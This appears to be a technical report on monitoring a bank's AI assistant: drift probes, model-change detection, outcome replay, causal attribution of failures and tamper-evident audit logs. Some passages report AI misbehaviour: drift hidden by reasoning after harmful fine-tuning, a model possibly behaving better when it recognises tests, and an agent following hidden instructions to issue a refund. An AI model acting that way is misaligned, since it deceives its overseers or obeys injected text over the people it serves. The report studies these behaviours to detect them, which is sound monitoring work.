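Qwen with reasoning on gave the aligned answer to about 95 per cent of the self-interest probes, so its answers varied little and small drops were easier to detect. For the other two rows, detecting a 5-point change in self-interest would take about 50 and 140 question groups. The classifier caused only 2 to 16 per cent of the noise, so adding questions would improve the bank's precision more than a better classifier would.

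The bank also needs a separate result for each policy. In a preliminary run, Kaplan combined seven tendencies into one score. For a model trained on harmful advice, that score fell by only 2.6 points, which was within the noise, even though the model's self-interest score had fallen by about 18 points.

### Reasoning can hide drift

Kaplan fine-tuned both models on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful training answers to produce drift of known strength. The reference was the same model fine-tuned only on correct answers, because fine-tuning can change behaviour even when the data is harmless. Fine-tuning on correct medical advice alone cut Llama's refusals of harmful requests by 19 points. A bank that fine-tunes its assistant on ordinary support conversations should therefore check whether the assistant still refuses the requests it should.

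The table shows drift on the self-interest questions, in percentage points.

| Harmful share of training answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not tested |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not tested |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

With 75 per cent harmful answers, the drift was 1.2 points with reasoning on and 30.4 points with it off, although the model's weights were identical. The measurement with reasoning on was precise enough to reveal a larger change, since its 90 per cent interval lay within 3 points of zero, but it was a poor guide to the model's behaviour with reasoning off. On new medical questions, the same model gave harmful advice 2 per cent of the time with reasoning and 42 per cent of the time without it.

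The exact size of the hidden drift is less certain. Without reasoning, the same fine-tuned model drifted by 20.9 points in a later experiment and 22.9 in another, both far above the 1.2 points measured with reasoning on.

Allowing the model 256 tokens of reasoning, or a few sentences, hid most of the drift, reducing it from 20.9 to 4.7 points. This is possibly because the training examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how the model answers directly. Reasoning may also let the model's original safety training take effect. Kaplan found little sign that the model was planning bad answers and then covering them up, since only 6 of 349 replies combined misaligned reasoning with an aligned answer.

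The bank might switch reasoning off on its phone line to avoid long pauses, but leave it on in chat. It should run the probes with each setting it uses, including any token limit that cuts reasoning short. It should also count the probes that receive no answer, because that count can reveal a change without a judge. Qwen almost never ran out of tokens before fine-tuning, but afterwards it ran out at least once on 30 per cent of probes, even when all the training answers were correct.

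The experiments are limited because they used two small text models, and Kaplan caused the drift on purpose instead of observing a provider's updates. Most of the harmful shares were tested with only one training run. A model that recognises tests could also behave better on them than in real use. Two AI judges rated the probes about 6 out of 7 for resembling a test, but answers to the questions that looked most like tests drifted no less than answers to the others. The bank could reduce this risk by basing its probes on the way customers write.

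### How many answers a small change needs

The bank's original concern was a rise in refusals from 2 to 3 per cent. To find a change of that size with 80 per cent power, the number of independent answers needed in each period is:

n = 2.8² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

With p₁ = 0.02 and p₂ = 0.03, the required sample is 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0291) / 0.0001, or about 3,800 answers per period. A bank that sent 100 independent probes a night would need 38 nights before the change and 38 after it. With only 200 answers per period, refusals would have to rise from 2 to about 8 per cent for the test to be likely to detect the change.

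Answers to rewordings of the same probe are not independent. In Kaplan's data, the similarity among such answers multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three, which would raise the number of answers needed to about 11,500. Comparing each probe's answers with earlier answers to the same probe could reduce this number, depending on how consistently the assistant answers it.

Testing with borderline questions takes fewer answers to detect a change. If the assistant declines half of them before an update and 65 per cent afterwards, about 170 answers from each period are enough to detect the difference. The result would show that the assistant had become more cautious, but not how many ordinary customers would notice.

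### Cheap tests of whether the model changed at all

The bank can run a much cheaper test continuously and save the full set of probes for when something seems to have changed. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send a model the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply. Some providers also return the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens, which are the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigns to them. These numbers vary slightly between identical requests because of server load and hardware.

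The test therefore averages each token's log-probability over, for example, ten requests before and ten after a suspected change. It then averages the absolute differences over all *n* tokens:

S = (1/n) × Σ |average before − average after|

If one token's average moves from −0.9 to −1.3 and another's from −1.6 to −1.4, S is (0.4 + 0.2)/2, or 0.3. To see how easily chance could produce this value, the test compares it with the values from random splits of the 20 requests, as with MMD.

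Chauvin and colleagues tested this method on 290 altered copies of five small open models. On average, an altered copy had a 91.5 per cent chance of producing a larger S than an unaltered one, and the test could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. A test with 100 algebra questions scored 87.8 per cent on the same measure, and a comparison of 50-token replies scored 67.0 per cent. All three had difficulty detecting changes made with LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that changes the model much less per step. Kaplan's harmful fine-tuning also used LoRA, though with far more training, so failing to detect a change does not prove that behaviour is unchanged.

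At GPT-4.1's prices, sending one request an hour costs $0.14 a year, while comparing replies costs $146 and using the algebra questions costs $332. At one request an hour, the bank would wait ten hours to collect ten new responses.

The team also monitored 189 live services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. None of the providers they contacted confirmed one. In at least one case the probabilities had stayed the same and only the text of the tokens had changed, probably because the service had made a superficial change to how it converted tokens to text. The test cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware. If it raises an alarm, the bank should therefore run its full set of probes, not withdraw the model.

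Only 23 per cent of the services that responded on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model APIs, returned log-probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) detect changes without them by searching for prompts for which the two most likely first tokens are almost equally likely. At the lowest temperature, even a tiny change in the model can make nearly all the replies start with the same one of those tokens. Their test costs about a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest method that uses only the text of replies.

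A fault may affect only some servers. The same paper cites infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that affected 16 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at their peak and went undetected for weeks. If a fault hit 16 per cent of requests at random, ten test requests would all miss it 17 per cent of the time. The bank should therefore spread its requests over the day.

**Comparing with a local copy.** A bank that rents an open-weight model can run its own copy as a reference, because the weights are public. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) send 100 ordinary prompts to the service once each and to the local copy 100 times each. They score every reply by how highly the local model ranks its tokens. For each prompt, they then find where the service's reply falls among the 100 local ones. If the two models are the same, every position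 is equally likely, so the 100 positions should be spread evenly, and bunching indicates that the models differ.

Zhu and colleagues averaged the chance of detecting an altered model over the full range of traffic it could receive, from no requests to all of them. For hidden instructions that made the model ignore its safety rules, the average was 86 to 90 per cent. For models compressed to 4 bits per weight, which are cheaper to run, it was 39 to 64 per cent. For models compressed to 8 bits, it was 5 to 13 per cent, barely better than the 5 per cent false-alarm rate.

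A detected change can be harmless. A rival test that compares replies letter by letter flagged one hosted Mistral model every time, because the service left out a space at the start of each reply. Restoring the space reduced the rate to 21 per cent.

**Comparing answer frequencies.** *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes how to test closed models with simple choices, such as picking a number from a list. Models favour different answers, so the frequencies of their answers can help identify them. The test asks five questions 50 times each and compares the results with 1,000 stored answers per question. For the four models in the cost analysis, including GPT-6 Sol, one test cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents and gave the right verdict more than 99.5 per cent of the time.

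Miao and colleagues had to tell 16 different models apart, which is easier than finding a small update to one of them. Changes to the system prompt or sampling settings could also set off an alarm even if the model stayed the same. The bank should record the prompt and settings with each fingerprint, or it could mistake its own edit to the prompt for a change by the provider.

### Counting changed outcomes before a release

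When the bank plans an update itself, it can replay stored requests through the old and new versions before release. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose measuring the share of requests whose outcome differs:

D = share of requests for which old outcome ≠ new outcome

An outcome is a broad type of response, such as answering, declining or passing the customer to staff. Suppose the bank replays 1,000 requests, and the model answers some and declines the rest.

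| | New version answers | New version declines |
|---|---|---|
| Old version answers | 962 | 14 |
| Old version declines | 12 | 12 |

The refusal rate barely changes, from 2.4 to 2.6 per cent, but 26 requests have a different outcome, so D is 2.6 per cent. Staff can read all 26. They should start with the 12 that only the new version answers, because those answers could include forbidden advice.

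Some of the 26 may be due to chance. The bank can estimate how many by replaying the requests through the old version twice. Kaplan reports that Chen and colleagues found that, when asked again, GPT-3.5 disagreed with itself 2.8 per cent of the time and GPT-4 7.0 per cent. With that much noise, a D of 2.6 per cent would be no evidence of a change.

Abbas and colleagues propose the measure but do not test it. They note that a changed outcome may be an improvement, and that D misses changes within one type of outcome. For example, D would miss a change from "the tracker has the lower charges" to "the tracker is the better deal", because both count as answers, even though the second breaks the bank's policy. The bank therefore also has to score the replayed answers against its policies.

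### When the judge is the source of the change

An AI judge usually does that scoring, and its provider can update it too. Suppose the judge finds breaches in 4 per cent of May's answers and 7 per cent of June's, and its provider released a new version in between. The bank runs May's stored answers through the new judge, which finds breaches in 6.5 per cent of them. The change of judge therefore accounts for 2.5 points of the 3-point rise.

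The bank can run this check only if it has kept every answer. It should keep the judge's version, prompt and settings constant, and before switching judges, it should score the same stored answers with both the old judge and the new one. Kirgis and colleagues used one dated version of GPT-5 to grade both the August and the October conversations, so an update to the judge cannot explain the reversal they found.

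Kaplan's argument that a judge's errors cancel out when it scores both versions of a model is only partly true, because missed breaches shrink the measured change. In one check, Kaplan's classifier recognised 77 per cent of harmful medical answers and wrongly flagged none of the correct ones. Such a judge would measure a real rise of 10 percentage points as 7.7. If an update introduced a kind of breach that the judge never recognises, the measured change would be zero.

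People need to check some of the AI judge's verdicts, but these reviewers may disagree with one another. When Kirgis and colleagues had two research assistants grade the same replies, the correlation between their scores was 0.68 for suggestions of outside help and only 0.09 for harmful advice. Across all eight behaviours it was 0.41, slightly lower than the AI judge's correlation with each research assistant, which was about 0.5. The bank should therefore have reviewers answer the two questions of fact from its advice policy instead of giving a general impression.

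Reviewers can also become stricter over time. To keep this from looking like drift, the bank can mix old and new answers and hide the dates. The sample should be larger than Kaplan's main check of the classifier, which covered 60 replies. An AI assistant labelled all of them, and Kaplan labelled 20.

### Fixed photographs, recordings and clips

The same method can work for other modalities if the bank stores the exact files and sends them unchanged each time. A question group might replace its six rewordings with six photographs of the same list of funds, taken at different angles and in different light, each with the message "This one?" For calls, six people with different accents could record the same question. The group would still count as one independent piece of evidence, since a model that misinterprets the question will probably do so in all six versions.

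The bank should also store the converted version of each file that the model receives, such as a transcript, a smaller photograph or a few frames from a clip. If the assistant's answer to a recording changes, comparing the new transcript with the stored one shows whether speech recognition was the cause. If the same question still gets the old answer when typed, the problem is probably in how the system handles sound.

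Video needs a null test even if the model always gives the same answer to the same frames. If the service samples frames from a random starting point, two runs on the same clip could produce different answers. The bank can fix the starting point to test the model alone, or leave it random to test what customers experience.

The bank can transcribe spoken answers with a fixed version of a speech recogniser and score the text as usual. People would still have to listen to a sample, because the voice might become rushed or hard to understand even if the words stayed the same.

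Kaplan cites one direct finding on a multimodal system. Gulati and Raval (2026) fine-tuned an AI agent that handles images and text, and its misalignment grew steadily with the size of the trained adapter. This shows that fine-tuning can cause drift in such systems, but not how small a change the bank's own photographs or recordings could reveal. Kaplan's figures for the smallest detectable change come from text alone, so the bank has to measure the noise separately for each modality.

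## Linking tests before launch with events in production

Suppose a customer phones a bank's AI assistant in June and reads out her card number, and the assistant repeats all sixteen digits. When she complains the next day, the bank has test results from April, a drift alarm from the previous week and a recording of the call. To connect these records, staff need to know which model, prompt, policy, guardrail and thresholds were live during the call, which tests supported that combination, and who approved it.

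The bank's other records each cover only part of this. A model card describes a model at the time of its release, so it can't show that the bank changed the prompt in June. Experiment trackers store the settings and scores of training runs for developers, but they usually don't record who accepted a poor score or why. An ordinary server log would show that the call lasted four minutes and ended without an error. Ojewale and colleagues designed their audit trail to link technical records like these to the decisions people made about them.

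### How different records enter one timeline

The design has three layers, called capture, store and use. In the capture layer, small pieces of code called emitters record each relevant event in the bank's existing software. Emitters in the test software record evaluations, those in the release software record deployments and settings changes, and those in the guardrails and monitors record blocks, drift alarms and incidents.

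People add records of their own decisions. An approval might allow a model to go live. A risk waiver permits an exception to a normal control, within limits of time or scope. An attestation is a formal statement, for example that the bank has a licence for its training data. Each decision record gives the owner, the reasons, the versions it covers, any conditions and the supporting documents.

These records all have the same core fields, and the store layer keeps them in order in one log that accepts additions but not edits. In the use layer, reviewers check the log for tampering, filter it, compare versions and export the relevant part.

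| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| event_id, timestamp | A unique name for the record and the time of the event |
| system, actor | The software involved, and the person or program that acted |
| event_type | For example, an evaluation, a waiver or an incident |
| model_id, dataset_id, deployment_id | Identifiers that records from different systems share |
| details | Anything else, in free form |
| prev_hash, curr_hash, optional signature | Codes that make later changes detectable |

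The shared identifiers let a reviewer trace a production event back to the tests and approvals behind it. However, the core fields have no identifiers for the prompt, policy, guardrail or threshold. Those go into the free-form details, where two teams could easily describe the same setting differently. The bank can avoid this by giving every live combination its own deployment identifier and listing all the combination's versions and thresholds in one record. It then needs to store only that identifier with each customer request.

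Ojewale and colleagues also allow for "profiles", which add required fields and rules for a particular sector. One of their examples is a rule that an approval must precede every deployment.

They built a small Python library as a proof of concept. It can record training runs, datasets, web requests and human decisions, and check whether anyone has altered the log. They describe the added work as modest, but they did not measure how much the library slows a service, how well it handles millions of records, or whether it helps investigators. Their bank and hospital cases are hypothetical. The library also has no built-in way to log events from guardrails or drift monitors, so the bank would have to record them with the library's general-purpose logger.

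### From a failed voice test to an incident

The bank's card check is a short program that searches each drafted reply for sixteen digits before the assistant speaks it.

| Date | Event | Contents | Actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 April | Approval | Model 4 and prompt 9 may serve phone calls if they pass voice test T-31. | Model risk committee |
| 24 April | Evaluation | In T-31, card check 2 caught 188 of 200 full card numbers. The pass mark was 198. All 12 misses contained words such as "double four". | Test software |
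| 28 April | Risk waiver | The service may launch for 5% of callers until 31 May, while engineers fix the card check. | Head of phone banking |
| 1 May | Deployment completed | V-12: model 4, prompt 9, speech recogniser 3.1, card policy 1, card check 2. | Release software |
| 6 May | Guardrail triggered | Card check 2 blocked a reply in call 1204. | Card check |
| 3 June | Configuration changed | V-13: prompt 10 replaces prompt 9, and recogniser 3.2 replaces 3.1. | Voice engineer |
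| 5 June | Drift detected | Blocks by the card check fell from about five a day to none. Staff closed the alarm as an improvement. | Drift monitor |
| 8 June | Response sent | V-13 answered call 5521, and card check 2 passed the reply. | Voice service |
| 9 June | Incident opened | The caller in 5521 reports that the assistant repeated her full card number. | Complaints team |
| 9 June | Rollout changed | Voice service off for all callers. | Duty engineer |

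Investigators can use the record of call 5521 to find V-13, and from there the exact versions that were live. The only voice test had used prompt 9 and recogniser 3.1, so nobody had tested the live combination. The waiver had expired eight days before the call, and no approval covered the change on 3 June. If the bank's profile had required a valid approval or waiver for every change of settings, the release software could have blocked the 3 June change.

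Staff also misread the drift alarm. A fall in blocks can mean that the assistant is breaking the policy less often or that the check has stopped detecting violations. Reading a few dozen of the replies that passed would have shown which.

The bank has to log the guardrail's passes as well as its blocks. If it had logged only blocks, it would have a record for call 1204 but none for call 5521. It also needs the call identifier on every record, because the recogniser, model and guardrail may run on different servers. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that communication delays make it impossible to capture the state of every part of a large distributed system at the same instant, so matching records by time alone could join the wrong ones.

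Once investigators know that V-13 was at fault, they can run a corrected card check over all the replies it sent. This would find other callers who heard their card numbers and did not complain.

### Finding the cause by replay

A participant in Rao and colleagues' workshops asked, "If harm arises, is there some way to backtrack?" The timeline alone doesn't make this possible because, as Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge, it shows the order of events but not their causes. The prompt and the recogniser both changed on 3 June, and either could be responsible. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that reading a finished transcript isn't enough to distinguish a cause from something that happened alongside it.

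The bank can instead replay the stored recording through the system, changing one component at a time. It should start with the unchanged V-13 as a control and repeat each combination many times because the model's answers vary. Suppose 100 replays of each combination give these results.

| Recogniser | Prompt | Drafts that repeat the full number | Replies in which the caller would hear it |
|---|---|---|---|
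| 3.1 (old) | 9 (old) | 2 | 0 |
| 3.2 (new) | 9 (old) | 2 | 2 |
| 3.1 (old) | 10 (new) | 90 | 0 |
| 3.2 (new) | 10 (new) | 88 | 88 |

Prompt 10 instructs the assistant to confirm customers' details by repeating them. Recogniser 3.2 writes numbers as words, and the assistant copies that form. The card check looks only for numerals, so it misses card numbers written this way. The breach is common only when prompt 10 and recogniser 3.2 are used together.

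Testing each change separately would therefore give a misleading total. Restoring the old recogniser removes all 88 breaches and restoring the old prompt removes 86, which adds up to 174. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, deals with this problem in the work of AI agents, where two steps may cause a failure only together. Shah uses the Shapley value, which averages the effect of each change over every order in which the changes could occur:

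recogniser's share = [(2 − 0) + (88 − 0)] / 2 = 45

prompt's share = [(0 − 0) + (88 − 2)] / 2 = 43

In an artificial failure with known causes, Shah's software assigned 0.44 and 0.45 of the responsibility to the two steps that caused it and about zero to an irrelevant step. Shah validated the method only on artificial cases, so its accuracy on real failures is unknown.

These shares cover only the components that changed. Card check 2 was the same in all four rows, so it has no share, even though in April it had already failed to recognise numbers written as words. The bank should also replay the call with a corrected check that converts words to digits. If the breaches disappear, fixing the check is probably better than going back to the old recogniser, since it would also deal with the 12 misses in the original test.

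Repeated runs matter because a single success can be luck. *CausalFlow* (2026) counts a step as responsible if at least one of several replacements turns the failure into a success. That works if the program gives the same result every time. But at the bank, 12 of the 100 unchanged replays ended without a breach, so five replacements that had no effect would have a 47 per cent chance of producing at least one success.

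**Longer tasks.** If the assistant can also take actions, a harmful action may result from an error at an earlier step. In Shah's example, a support agent reads a message with hidden instructions, decides to give a refund and then issues it. Issuing the refund only carries out the decision. Shah's software has the model decide again at each step, and identifies the last step at which a new decision still significantly changes the outcome. It can also replace a tool's result, edit the conversation history or swap in another model. Shah's demonstrations use simulated tools. The bank should use them too, because 400 replays with live tools could order 400 replacement cards.

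Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested how well saved states reproduce an original run. They used a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, and a fixed set of rules instead of a language model. Even when the restored state was identical to the saved one, the continuation differed from the original run in 9 of 24 cases with a 5 per cent tool failure rate, and in 20 of 24 with a 20 per cent rate. The saved state had left out the position in the random number sequence. When they saved and restored that too, all the differences disappeared.

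In the experiment, the five restored copies of each state always matched one another, even when all five differed from the original. The bank therefore has to check a replay's transcript, draft and verdict against those it stored during the live call, not against other replays. Comparing final results alone would also have missed the problem, because the result of the simulated task never differed. The experiment did not show whether such differences affect the behaviour of a real model.

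In the bank's case, the missing part might be the customer's account data, a document that the assistant looked up or an earlier turn of the conversation. A model on a provider's servers may give different answers even when the replay includes all of these. For such cases, Pakhomov and Nijkamp suggest checking that replays and live runs agree within a margin chosen in advance. One call can't show how often V-13 originally repeated card numbers, so the bank would need to include other calls from the same week. If 100 replays of the unchanged V-13 produced no breach, the bank should look for a missing input or a change in the model before it blames any component.

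After the repair, the bank should add the call recording to voice test T-31, along with the incident's identifier. Reviewers can then see why the test includes that recording and whether each later version passes it.

### What to keep for images, audio and video

The bank could replay the recording because it had kept it and knew which recogniser had processed it. The bank needs a record of both the original file and the converted version, as it does for its fixed probes.

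| Modality | Original | What the guardrail received | Conversion details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | Hash of the photograph as uploaded | The resized picture and any text that software found in it | Picture size, version of the text-recognition software |
| Audio | Hash of the recording | The transcript, with the time of each word | Recogniser version, language setting, codec |
| Video | Hash of the clip | The sampled frames and their times, and the transcript of any speech | Sampling interval, starting point, frame size |

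A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and in practice any change to the file produces a different one. Comparing hashes shows whether the archived recording is the one the assistant received. The bank should compute the hash as soon as the file arrives, because an app that recompresses a photograph will change the hash even if the picture looks the same. The web emitter in Ojewale and colleagues' library stores hashes and, optionally, a short preview. Because a file can't be recreated from its hash, the bank would have to keep the recording itself somewhere with stricter access controls.

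Knowing when a guardrail's video frames were sampled can change the diagnosis of a missed detection. Suppose a bank card is readable from second 14 to second 16 of a clip, and the guardrail passes the clip. An investigator who watches it will probably conclude that the guardrail failed to recognise a card. But if the guardrail received frames from seconds 3, 8, 13 and 18, the card was in none of them, so the bank needs to sample frames more often, and retraining the guardrail would not help.

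Timestamps from a call can show whether a guardrail's verdict was wrong or late. If the assistant starts speaking at 52.1 seconds and the guardrail blocks the reply at 52.6, the verdict was right, but the caller may already have heard its first digits. Both times have to come from the same clock.

### What logging standards cover

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that gives software a common format for logs and performance data. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* set out how to record a call to a generative model. The fields include the model requested, the model that responded, the temperature, the token limit, identifiers for the conversation and the response, and the type of output requested, such as text, image or speech.

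By default, software that follows these conventions does not record instructions, inputs or outputs, which may be sensitive and large. For production systems with sensitive data, the conventions recommend storing the content separately and putting references to it in the log. They do not yet define a common format for those references, so the bank would have to choose its own way to link call 5521 to its recording.

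OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* add a record for evaluation results, with a name, score, label, explanation and response identifier. The bank could use this record for guardrail scores, but it has no fields for the threshold, the policy version, an approval or a waiver. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reported that the conventions had moved to their own repository in June and still had no official release on 21 August, so the bank should record which version its software follows.

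Some vendors record more detail about guardrails. Microsoft's *Interface GuardrailDetails*, part of its own OpenTelemetry package, has fields for the versions of the guardrail and the policy, the decision and its reason, and a hash of the input. It requires only the decision and the type of content or action checked, and it has no dedicated field for the score or threshold. According to NVIDIA's *LLMRails Span Reference*, NeMo Guardrails creates a separate entry for each request, each check that ran, each action within a check and each call to a model. A check that never ran has no entry, so the bank has to compare the entries with a list of expected checks to find any that are missing.

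Formal standards for logging are also being developed. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, the international standard ISO/IEC 24970 describes common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems, and is meant to be used alongside a risk management system. VDE's *A look into draft standards for AI system logging* explains that a related European draft, EN 18229-1, covers how to choose which events to log based on risk, and which events deployers need for monitoring. Neither was final in June, when *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reviewed them.

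### Linking the bank's records with its suppliers'

The supplier of the speech recogniser may know why version 3.2 writes numbers as words, but it may be unwilling or unable to share its internal logs. Rao and colleagues cite research on the legal obstacles, which include privacy commitments to business customers and personal data that companies can't share without consent.

Ojewale and colleagues propose signed pointers for this situation. A pointer gives the address of the supplier's log, the identifiers of the log and the event, and a few fields that are safe to share, such as a version number, a file hash or a short attestation. For recogniser 3.2, these fields might say "released 2 June, passed evaluation E-88, number format changed". The bank would store the pointer in its own record of 3 June. After the incident, the bank could send the supplier a pointer to its record of call 5521,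 with the recogniser's version and the recording's hash but not the recording itself.

The signature confirms who made the statement and that nobody has altered it, but not that it is true or complete. If the supplier had left out the new number format, the signature would still have been valid, and the bank would have had no warning. An auditor who doubts a statement needs to see the record behind it, so the bank's contract should specify who may open that record and when.

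The bank loses much more when a provider changes a model without disclosing it. Suppose the provider had also altered model 4 on 3 June but kept the same name. The timeline would show no model change, and test T-31 would seem to still apply, although the model it tested was no longer live. OpenTelemetry's field for the responding model would show the same name as before. Only the provider would have a copy of the old model, so the bank couldn't include it in its replays. All four rows of the replay table would use the new model, so the bank couldn't tell how much the model had contributed to the breach.

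Regular tests for model changes, such as tracking the probabilities of the first token, can fill part of this gap. If the test found no difference on 2 June but a clear one on 3 June, the bank could add a suspected change between those dates to the timeline. It should not record the change as confirmed, since new hardware can cause the same difference. The bank could then compare the model's current answers to its fixed probes with those it stored in May, which may be its only evidence of how the old model behaved.

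## Making records durable and tampering detectable

While the bank investigates call 5521, someone there might want to change the expiry date on the 28 April waiver from 31 May to 30 June. That would make it look as if the voice service still had permission to run when the assistant repeated the card number. The prev_hash and curr_hash fields in Ojewale and colleagues' records are meant to expose edits like this.

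### Chaining records together

The bank can hash log records as it does recordings. SHA-256, a common hash function from NIST's *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2015), produces a 32-byte hash for a record of any length. NIST calls such functions secure because nobody can feasibly find a message that matches a given hash, or two messages with the same hash. But a hash stored beside a record gives little protection, because anyone who edits the record can compute a new hash for it.

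In a hash chain, each record's hash also covers the hash of the record before it:

hash of record i = H(record i ‖ hash of record i − 1)

Here H is the hash function, and ‖ joins the two pieces. The table shows three of the bank's records, with invented four-character codes in place of real hashes.

| Record | Contents | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 April: card check 2 caught 188 of 200 numbers | 0000 | 7c1e |
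| 2 | 28 April: waiver until 31 May | 7c1e | a93f |
| 3 | 1 May: V-12 deployed | a93f | 52d8 |

If someone changes "31 May" to "30 June" in record 2, its recomputed hash, say e06b, no longer matches the stored a93f. Replacing the stored hash with e06b is not enough, because record 3 still contains a93f. Correcting record 3 as well changes its own hash from 52d8 to, say, 1f47.

An employee who can write to the whole log can make all these changes, and the new chain will pass every check. The only remaining evidence of the tampering would be a copy of 52d8 that the employee cannot reach.

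In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested a plain hash chain against tampering at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. The chain exposed nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions, missing only changes to the last record, because no later record contains its hash. It exposed none of ten alternative histories in which all the hashes were consistent. *PerceptFence* (2026), which describes a filter for AI assistants that view a user's shared screen, reports a similar gap in its own chain check, which accepts an empty log or one with the latest records cut off.

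### Signatures, witnesses and checkpoints

A signer creates a digital signature with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. If the release software signs deployment records with a key that the log's administrators can't use, those administrators can't forge a record. But someone who controls both the log and the key can rewrite the chain of records and sign the new version.

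Some logging systems replace their secret key after every record and overwrite the old one, so an intruder who takes over the server today can't forge yesterday's records. An intruder might instead delete the latest records and restore an older integrity code from storage. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) introduces Nitro, an operating-system logger that encrypts its stored codes to prevent this. Such designs protect an honest operator from intruders, but a dishonest operator could keep a copy of the first key and derive all the others from it.

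To guard against tampering by its own staff, the bank needs an outside party to hold evidence. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that an append-only log still requires trust in the operator if it runs within the operator's own trust domain. An individual draft submitted to the IETF (2026), the body that develops internet standards, defines a checkpoint as a signed statement of a log's state at a given size. It defines a witness as an outside party that checks each new checkpoint against earlier ones and keeps or countersigns it.

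If the bank had sent its auditor a checkpoint containing 52d8 on 1 May, the rewritten chain ending in 1f47 would not match it. Checkpoints can also expose backdating. If someone adds an approval on 9 June and dates it 2 June, it will be missing from the log that the 5 June checkpoint covers.

A dishonest bank could still keep two histories and show one to its auditor and the other to its regulator. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) warns of this problem in public logs of website certificates. The specification *tlog cosignature* addresses it by having readers require countersignatures from several witnesses. One witness is not enough because a countersignature shows only that this witness has not been shown a conflicting history (mailing-list message from the transparency-log project Sigsum, 2022).

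### Checking one record without reading the rest

To check one early record against a checkpoint in a simple chain, an auditor has to process every record after it. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing records in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, and so on until one hash remains, called the root.

Take seven records with hashes a to g. The tree combines a and b into ab, c and d into cd, and e and f into ef. It then combines ab and cd into abcd, and ef and g into efg. The root is the hash of abcd and efg together. To check the fourth record, the auditor needs the record itself, the published root and three other hashes (c, ab and efg):

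1. Hash the record to get d.
2. Combine c and d to get cd.
3. Combine ab and cd to get abcd.
4. Combine abcd and efg, and compare the result with the root.

The real standard also puts different marker bytes in front of records and pairs, so nobody can pass one off as the other. Each doubling of the log adds about one hash to the proof, so a proof for a log of a million records needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. *Right to History* (2026) cites earlier work in which a log of 80 million events needed about 3 kilobytes of proof. The auditor doesn't have to see other customers' records.

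A witness can use the same tree to check that the log has only grown. If the witness holds abcd from when the log had four records, the bank sends it efg and the new root. The witness combines abcd with efg, and if the result matches the new root, the first four records are unchanged.

### When the assistant may answer

None of this helps if a crash destroys a record before it reaches the disk. Suppose the output guardrail passes a reply, the assistant starts to speak and the server loses power a few milliseconds later. If the record existed only in memory, the bank has no evidence of what the caller heard. RuntimeGuard-AI V2, a research prototype from August 2026, requires the bank to choose explicitly between speed and protection against this loss.

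*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) rebuilds an earlier system because that system's released prototype had not reproduced the performance claims in its paper. The new version is smaller and leaves out the cryptographic proof component, which Beshane describes as unrelated to the task.

For each request, the system applies the policy, assigns the next sequence number, writes a record and signs a receipt. The record includes a hash of the exact policy text. The system's three storage modes differ in what must finish before the caller gets the decision. In the main test, four workers sent 2,048-byte prompts.

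| Mode | What finishes before the answer | Median delay | 99th percentile | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy check only, for comparison | No record | 0.0009 ms | 0.003 ms | 1,717,597 |
| Buffered | The operating system has the record, perhaps only in memory | 0.14 ms | 0.24 ms | 27,193 |
| Data sync | The record's data is on the storage device | 16.0 ms | 34.0 ms | 240 |
| Full sync | The data and the file's details are on the storage device | 16.0 ms | 29.7 ms | 244 |

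All three modes return a signed receipt, but a buffered receipt is marked as not yet durable. Waiting for storage made the system about 112 times slower, though the bank could probably still do it. A million requests a day is about 12 a second, so one synchronised record per request would fit within the limit even at ten times the average load. At that load, separate records for the input and output checks would nearly reach the limit.

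The delay would probably also be shorter than 16 milliseconds at the bank. Records must enter the log one at a time, and the test kept every worker busy, so most of the delay was waiting in line. The median delay was about 4 milliseconds with one worker and 32 with eight, but throughput hardly changed. Even 16 milliseconds is short compared with the 100 that Uber allows for a guardrail call.

These figures come from a test on one computer, an Apple M4 Pro, with a simple text-matching rule as the policy and no AI model or network. The bank would therefore have to repeat the test on its own servers. A record is durable only if the storage device has saved the data when it reports that it has. Even then, a record on one disk is lost if that disk fails, so the bank needs copies elsewhere.

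**Receipts.** A receipt links a request to its record and sequence number, and shows whether the record was durable. If the bank's phone app keeps its receipts, an auditor can later demand the matching records, and any missing record is evidence against the bank. When the app repeats an identical request after a lost connection, the system returns the original decision without creating a second record. It rejects a request that has different contents but reuses an old identifier.

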